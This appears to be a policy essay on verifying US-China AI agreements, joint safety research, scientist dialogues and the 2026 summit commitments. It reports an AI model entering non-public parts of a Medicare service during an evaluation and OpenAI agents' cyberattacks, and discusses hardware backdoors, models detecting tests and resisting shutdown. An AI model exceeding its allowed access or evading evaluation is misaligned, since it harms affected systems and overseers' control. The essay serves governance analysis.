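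An agreement reached within the 6 to 12 months that Dario Amodei warned about would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras, interviews and direct access to code. Access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but it is what rivals are least willing to give.

### When checking reveals too much

This reluctance can make a deal fail even if the deal would benefit both states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state can use what it learns to attack or outcompete the other.

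In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. If the watcher has to rely on its own intelligence, the first state will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and k is what the program costs. If the program does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off the cheating state would be after success than after punishment, S is what the two states save by having a deal, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left side is what the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

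Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 20%, k is 0.2, G is 5 and S is 2. The expected gain from cheating is 0.7. If spies and satellites detect a program 10% of the time, the expected loss is 0.5, so the state cheats and no deal is possible. A deal would require a detection chance of at least 24%.

Inspections could raise the chance of detection to 24%, the minimum needed for a deal, but inspectors might also learn where the other state's data centers were and how to disable them. If any monitoring that gave more than a 15% chance of detection also revealed enough to make an attack worthwhile, no amount of inspection would work. If a better method revealed less about everything other than compliance, so that monitoring was safe up to a 30% chance of detection, a deal would be possible anywhere between 24% and 30%.

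According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. A state that obstructs inspectors is therefore not necessarily cheating. If China refused to let inspectors into a data center, American officials could not tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or protecting military secrets.

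AI inspections could expose secrets such as model weights. A list of data centers would identify targets for sabotage, and training records would show who was ahead, and that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

Waiting before each check would protect some secrets, because old code and results are worth less. Harack and colleagues list such delays among the terms states could bargain over. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, late detection makes it harder to sustain restraint. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four weeks, so an audit every three months might find a violation long after the model was finished.

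Politics, as well as technology, may affect how much monitoring rivals accept. Vaynman argues in a later book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Political change in Washington or Beijing could therefore make a new agreement possible as well as threaten an existing one.

### Checking without reading

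Privacy-preserving methods aim to answer a question about a computation without revealing the computation itself. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with four steps:

1. The developer's data center computes a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and models it uses and gives the fingerprints to the checker. They do not reveal the content, but a changed file would have a different fingerprint.
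2. The developer later sends the real files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints and run the agreed tests.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The fingerprints prove that nobody has changed the files, but not that the developer has submitted all of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose closing this gap by tapping every data cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world. The taps fingerprint all the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the files behind any fingerprint. Another device removes any signals hidden in the timing of messages. The design copies the traffic with simple optical splitters and needs no processor that both countries trust. Cankaya and colleagues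 estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The taps cover only the cables, so inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody carried data out by other means.

In principle, cryptography could replace much of this equipment. A developer can prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the model, but such proofs take far too much computing for large systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a much faster method that checks only selected paths through a calculation. But its proofs can currently expose some of the model's internal values and possibly its parameters. The researchers plan to add privacy later.

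*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to train or run a model. The customer picks some of the steps, and the system repeats them in a chip's protected mode and compares the results. This check may be enough between a business and its supplier, but a government with physical control of the chips and billions of dollars to spend would be much harder to guard against.

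The neutral data center is another weak point, because one break-in could expose both countries' secrets. Each country would also want to keep some of its tests secret so that the other could not train its models to pass them, but neither would want to run a rival's secret program on its best model. Harack and colleagues suggest methods for proving that a secret test does only what its owner claims, but acknowledge that these methods may never be perfect.

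### Whose hardware could both sides trust?

If the United States and China relied on AI chips to report violations, American officials would have to trust reports from Huawei chips, and Chinese officials would have to trust reports from Nvidia chips. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Scher and Thiergart add that any company in the supply chain might have built in a hidden weakness, or backdoor. China's national vulnerability database has already accused Anthropic's Claude of containing a backdoor, so Beijing would probably not trust reports from a sealed American chip.

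Simpler devices are more promising. A network tap does not have to be as fast as an AI chip, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory. They could also destroy random samples to look for tampering. If one device in 20 had a backdoor, examiners who opened 60 devices would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one backdoor, as long as they could recognize it. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

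Harack and colleagues also suggest running two systems side by side, one based on existing chip features and the other on network devices, so that a state would have to defeat both to cheat. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread even if both governments agreed on them, because factories would have to make the new chips and data centers replace their old ones. A faster option is to seal each existing chip and a secure processor together in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to three years.

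Physical control matters as much as design, because the United States or China could seize a neutral data center on its own soil. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a third country, but they warn that both sides might need years of joint work before they trusted the equipment. Off-switches are even more sensitive, because whoever controlled them could shut down a rival's economy or army. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

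For now, each country could reasonably trust the other's hardware only as far as its own inspectors could check it. Such checks might be enough to count chips or limit the connections between them, but not to rely on a chip's own record of what it has computed.

### Prototypes and Chinese research

The AI employees who called for pacing AI development in July 2026 wanted Washington to support tools of this kind, and engineers had already begun building some. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods, and publishes both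 failures and successes.

Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising. One rack is also much smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips, where small errors can hide a forbidden training run. But publishing failures is the right way to find out whether a method can withstand a determined opponent.

Chinese researchers also argue for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues that China and the United States should build methods of checking before they try to build trust. Dong wants independent tests that others can repeat, records that nobody can secretly alter, and cryptographic proofs that protect model weights. Dong notes that American institutions write most of the standards, American companies build the models, and access to the most advanced ones follows political alliances more closely than safety records.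 A test run only by Americans would therefore persuade few people in China. Dong accepts that Americans have equally good reason to doubt a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider has checked.

Some scholars at Tsinghua are less hopeful. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the university's security center, Sun Chenghao writes that verification problems and a lack of trust make openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems unlikely soon. He recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects. Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions of how to evaluate and test AI.

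On November 24, 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not verify about each other's AI. They argue that verification could allow more cooperation on dangers that cross borders. The paper is evidence that experts from both sides can discuss the problem in detail, but not that either government would open its data centers. For Beijing to rely on a device like Lucid's, Chinese engineers would need to be as free to attack it as Lucid's testers are, and American engineers would need the same access to Chinese devices.

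Dong also warns that a single certificate would not be enough, because developers update their models so quickly. The checks themselves could become outdated. Scher and Thiergart designed theirs to withstand human opponents and doubt the checks would work against a state helped by superintelligence, which might find new ways to make chips or break codes. Inspectors could change their rules within weeks, but replacing the security hardware in millions of chips would take years.

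## What can scientists from both sides safely work on together?

American engineers could attack a Chinese verification device only if both governments gave them access to it. Rivals have occasionally shared more than such access. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident, and that early links were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

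AI safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. For example, developers make models behave better through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but this also makes the models more useful. If Chinese and American scientists invented a similar technique together, each country would have less to fear from the other's AI, but the country that was behind might also catch up.

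Whether the leader should accept this depends on how much safety it gets for the lead it gives up. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both states will race whatever happens. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so it wins 88% of the time, and the winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Joint research then halves the lead, which lowers the leader's chance of winning to 73%. If the research also cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5%, the leader gains if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 0.54 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the risk falls only to 14%, the leader gains only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 12 times as bad as a safe win is good. Nobody knows before doing the research how much it will reduce the risk.

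### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues, who all work at Western institutions, try to judge this in advance for four areas of research. They consider four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than one's own side.
- It could reveal secrets, such as how a country's digital infrastructure works.
- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

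| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Leaked secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

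Verification is relatively safe to work on together because it mostly confirms things the developer already knows, such as how much compute a training run used. That does little to help anyone build a better model. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what a method will reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

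The main dangers of building verification tools together are that engineers might learn too much about a rival's hardware, or plant a weakness that would let their own country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also expect each side to trust a tool more if its own experts helped build it.

Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as assessing a new model, protecting its weights or reporting an accident. Working on them together carries little risk because they record what both sides already know. Some of this work would be useful immediately, since the US and China will need to agree for the incident channel on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and what information to send. But countries can use shared standards to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues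 note that China has made foreign companies follow some international telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had promoted, though they consider such abuse the exception.

Scientists from both sides could share infrastructure, meaning computers and software. They could use computers bought for safety research to build dangerous models instead, although sharing the machines would make this easier to notice. Big joint projects can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule.

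These ratings cover only risks, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later research. Protocols get the best ratings partly because they contain nothing new, so a government that chose projects by risk alone would tend to pick the ones it would learn least from. Chinese researchers might also have added a fifth risk, that Washington would use evidence of a dangerous Chinese model to justify tighter export controls.

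### A closer look at evaluations

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Working on them together is riskier than working on some other topics, partly because testers have to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Another reason is that a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons requires specialist knowledge of such weapons. A joint test may also give a rival's experts access to the model.

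Access to Chinese models for testing has become easier. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without China's cooperation because its weights are open. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the best American models, which are closed, so joint testing would require a bigger concession from the United States than from China.

Sharing dangerous knowledge is still a risk. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists issued a statement in London, which appears in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They recommended that the leading AI countries each develop "domestic capacity" to test models for hacking skills and the ability to help with biological misuse. So even these supporters of cooperation would have each country run its most sensitive tests at home, which is consistent with the ratings.

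Tests for loss of control are a better candidate for joint work than the overall rating suggests. Checking whether a model resists being shut down requires no knowledge of pathogens or power grids. Both sides also need tests that still work when a model detects it is being tested, a problem the Chinese standards committee TC260 also describes. Some risk would remain, because a method that draws out a model's hidden abilities also helps its developer use them.

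### Joint papers and joint tests

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, and it was still first in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues have complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign authors. The complete data end around the time the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, in October 2022, so they don't show how the rivalry since then has affected joint research.

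Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that cooperation on AI governance research grew stronger after January 2025 while cooperation on policy collapsed. Private foundations pay for most of the research cooperation, so governments cannot end it by withdrawing their money. Climate talks between China and the United States depended on support from their leaders and shrank during Trump's first term, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held twelve rounds. But Li's evidence is mainly meetings, joint statements and a glossary, which show that experts are still talking, not that they are doing more experiments together.

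Most joint testing has been between allies. In 2024 the American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and an international network of such institutes, which China had not joined, ran a pilot exercise. In December 2024 Concordia AI and a Singaporean foundation held a closed workshop on common approaches to safety testing, with more than 20 specialists from over six countries, but they did not run any tests. Joint testing also faces obstacles besides politics. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not reach a deal.

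### Rules for researchers

Academics who want to work with a partner in a rival country usually have to consider whether others could misuse the results and whether the partner has military links. They may also have to check the partner against sanctions lists, and the subject against the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods and technologies that American export law covers. The list includes some encryption software, and many verification methods rely on encryption. So export law could restrict joint work even on verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest.

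American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. But it generally exempts basic research that scientists are free to publish, which is another reason to develop verification tools openly.

Other rules restrict people, money and data. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 denied student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's strategy of "military-civil fusion". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people from federally funded research projects if they belong to a foreign talent program that the US government considers malign. Li wants Congress to ensure that researchers can get funding without having to avoid Chinese partners. China requires organizations to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, so a joint project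 that used such data would need state approval.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology. A scientist could pass all of them and still not know whether a planned project would help the rival build better AI.

### The Singapore Consensus

Meeting in a third country avoids some of these obstacles. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that produced *The Singapore Consensus* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. The priorities fall under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The signatories coordinated by agreeing on what to study, but they did not commit to collaborating on the research.

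*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth part on making society more resilient, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. It also compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each principle. This is protocol work, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest kind.

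The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all taking part as individuals. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office also contributed, as did researchers from CAICT, the Chinese academy that runs the *anquan* benchmark. Nobody from CAISI, DeepSeek or Moonshot is on the list.

Casper and colleagues argue that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". This is more convincing for agreeing on priorities than for sharing findings on all of them, because the priorities include harder tests of hacking skills and studies of how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon. Both kinds of evaluation could leak sensitive knowledge.

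Scientists from both sides have also reviewed existing research together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who all work in China, among its authors. An interim version of the first report in the series, from May 2024, involved 30 countries, including China and the United States.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known track-two meetings among scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the American nonprofit Safe AI Forum organizes. Yao and Zhang started them in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the main proposals from the meetings' statements up to 2025, and Tsinghua AIR has published the London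 statement.

| Dialogue | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements and institutions, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
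| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, global red lines that an international body would help to verify, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, including tests before release and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The scientists in Venice called AI safety a "global public good", meaning something that benefits everyone wherever it comes from. They wanted states to treat it as a separate area in which rivals could cooperate. Futurism found their statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

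In the London statement, scientists predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They wanted governments and developers to agree on how skilled at hacking an AI model could be before it had to be tested and its release delayed, with these limits "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, so such a rule would fall heavily on Chinese companies.

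The Beijing and Shanghai statements dealt largely with AI that deceives people or escapes control. In London the scientists also moved closer to governments' existing worries. They concentrated on criminals and terrorists, whom Washington and Beijing both fear, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger.

Even a joint statement can differ between languages. In English, the scientists ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they ask states to commit to working together on prevention. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

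The Safe AI Forum holds smaller meetings between the large dialogues. In March 2026 its staff visited several Chinese universities. They discussed international AI agreements at Peking University on March 3, according to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026). On March 6, at Tsinghua, they met experts from the China AI Safety and Development Association and CAICT (I-AIIG, 2026).

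On March 10 they held an afternoon workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai on national rules for frontier AI and how countries could coordinate them. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) lists two university research centers as co-organizers, one of them at Tongji University. Nearly twenty experts attended, most of them from Chinese institutions (Zhong, 2026, *Global AI Governance Workshop*). The visit maintained contacts while the governments were saying little to each other about AI, but on the American side it depended heavily on a single nonprofit.

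### Do governments listen?

Supporters of such dialogues often point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the Venice dialogue, so it has an interest in the comparison. Governments also had their own reasons for negotiating those treaties, so it is hard to isolate what the scientists contributed.

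In AI, the clearest link between a joint statement by scientists and a new institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In Venice, scientists called on states to support AI safety institutes (AGORA, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)*, 2024). Chinese experts launched the association five months later. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins. Three of its leading figures, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, had signed the Venice statement. But Britain and the United States already had such institutes, which gave China a reason to create a counterpart regardless of the statement.

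The dialogue may also have had an influence through CAICT. Two of the academy's experts, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the Shanghai statement, which recommended mandatory safety tests, and CAICT has since added frontier risks to its own tests. But an academy that tests AI models would have had other reasons to study the newest dangers.

The link to China's top leaders is weaker. After the Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that Xi Jinping first publicly mentioned a loss of control over AI, as far as is known, in a speech in July 2026, but it questions whether Chinese leaders share the scientists' concern about AI that pursues the wrong goals. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggests that, for these leaders, keeping control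 also means preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI.

In the London statement, the scientists called arrangements for sharing information about AI-enabled cyber threats among the leading AI countries "essential". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that five months later, in September, Washington and Beijing proposed a similar arrangement, the incident channel. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that summer may explain the proposal just as well as the scientists' statement.

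Critics can also point out that few people are involved. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four, although employees of Anthropic, Zhipu and ByteDance each signed at least one. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after two of those dialogues but none with serving American officials.

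The documents on this subject share contributors, and the later ones cite the earlier ones. The scientists in Venice recommended work on verification. The 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues cites the Venice dialogue when discussing verification, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus cites that paper. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, one of the paper's two lead authors, also signed the Venice statement and contributed to the 2026 consensus. Sören Mindermann helped write both the paper and the consensus. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the documents are not independent evidence of wide agreement.

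Experts can also influence policy by joining a government. Li gives the example of Jade Leung, who worked at an Oxford research center on AI governance and at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Li also recommends linking dialogue members to the American and Chinese standards bodies, and urges Congress to treat what the members learn as intelligence about China rather than a concession to it.

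The incident channel offers a chance to test whether cooperation between scientists influences governments. If Chinese and American experts published a joint definition of a serious AI incident and the two governments then used its wording, that influence would be easy to trace.

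## What have governments agreed so far?

China and the United States have published no definition of a serious AI incident, and most of their agreements on AI are equally vague. Some agreements appear in texts that both governments endorsed, and some in statements that each issued separately. Others are known only from one official's account of a conversation, and nobody can hold a government to a promise that only its rival has announced.

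### From Bletchley to Lima

The best-known text supported by both China and Western states is the Bletchley Declaration of November 1, 2023. In it, 28 countries and the EU recognized that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration did not require any country to test a model or withhold one from release.

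The next day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Six months later, Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign its statement. The 27 countries and the EU that signed planned to work out how severe a model's risks would have to be before it needed special safeguards.

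Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office.

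In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement, so neither can easily deny it. It covers the decision to launch, but not the computers that detect incoming missiles or advise a president. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see how decisions are made.

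The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so the new development in Lima was China's agreement. The promise may well hold without any checks, since no leader has much reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to whether the two countries could keep an agreement they would be tempted to break, such as a limit on AI training.

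### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), began with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. It is less clear what the leaders agreed about AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in July that China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, but he did not say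 what the consensus was.

The Washington summit in September produced more. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. President Trump expected no moves toward AI guardrails at the summit itself, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026). On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the two leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement.

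Late that night the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its three points on AI:

- The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.
- They agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".
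- They agreed to use the term "super intelligence", by which the Trump administration means advanced AI in general.

China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement that was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The Chinese name for the talks, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", does not mention safety. The ministry's earlier account of the leaders' meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), also referred only to AI. It reported that Xi wanted the two countries to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and to work together to prevent misuse.

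The different names are mostly harmless, but the term "SI incident" could cause confusion. A Chinese official who took "superintelligence" in its usual sense, as AI far beyond human ability, might conclude that no such incident could have happened yet.

Bessent described a larger agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. These were American expectations, and China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

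Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change of tone from September, but the guardrails don't prohibit anything until they are defined.

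The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a major action, or whether a person who launches a swarm of drones must also approve each target. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain, both countries had declined to sign principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, that 35 other countries accepted.

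Chinese state media did not confirm either agreement in their main account of the meeting. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the full Xinhua news agency report, says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". It also says the two sides plan to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Beijing may have left out the military pledge because it regarded the conversation as informal or because Bessent overstated the pledge, and Xi's general phrase about human control is consistent with either explanation.

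It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments had announced no separate date for it. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" simply meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and in that case the governments did what they had promised. But neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a separate session, or experts comparing ways to test models, in their accounts afterward.

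### How much do the promises bind?

Few of the agreements with China are specific, checkable and costly to break, as credible commitments should be.

| Commitment | Who confirms it | Specific? | Checkable? | Costly to break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both, in one text | Only on further study and meetings | Attendance is public | Barely |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both, in matching statements | Yes, for the launch decision | No | Yes, because a machine's mistake could be fatal to both |
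| AI dialogue, 2026 | Both | A deadline, but no shared agenda | Yes, if the sides announce meetings | Some embarrassment |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Both | No definition of an incident | Its existence, but seldom a missing alert | Only after a cover-up comes to light |
| Exchange on testing models, 2026 | United States | A subject, but no models or tests | Yes, if the sides announce it | Barely |
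| "Minimum guardrails", 2026 | United States | No | No | No |
| Humans in major military actions, 2026 | United States | Partly | Hardly, before a war | Perhaps, if allies object |

None of these commitments would delay a frontier model by a day. A promise of real restraint would face a harder test. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used at the start, a state gains 0.5 by racing, whatever the other does. If the other side would detect a breach with probability q and impose a penalty F, the promise holds only if

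q × F > 0.5.

With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2, more than the 1.5 a state gets from racing alone. If the promise is too vague for anyone to say what would break it, the chance of detection is close to zero and no realistic penalty is enough.

In a trust dilemma, vague promises can still help a little, and regular meetings give officials practice dealing with each other before a crisis. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was meant to make stability more durable. Sarah Kreps is more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She accepts that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but says that because both see AI as a way to compete, it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

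Their views are compatible, because talks may prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis even if they do not slow the race that makes a crisis more likely.

### Inside the incident channel

The channel is the most practical of the 2026 agreements, since both governments confirmed it and both would benefit from a warning. But two days after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said who would staff it or what either should do after an alert.

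An incident in June 2026 shows why the reporting threshold is hard to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the damage might have been too small to report as a threat to national security. But Chinese security officials who found an American AI inside a government health system would surely have wanted to know that nobody had sent it.

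The EU's AI Act is more precise, defining a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. The United States and China could use similar categories, but five days is far too long when one nuclear power suspects another of an attack.

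A low threshold would produce more warnings, and each warning could reveal what a country's unreleased models can do. In a simple calculation, a government should send an alert if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise mistake the accident for an attack, L is the harm from such a mistake, and c is the cost of revealing the accident. If L is 100 times c, a 1% chance of misunderstanding is enough. If the alert would give away a valuable secret, so that L is only five times c, the chance has to exceed 20%. The country with more advanced models has more secrets of this kind, so it may stay silent more often, like the leading laboratories in Ding's model of safety warnings.

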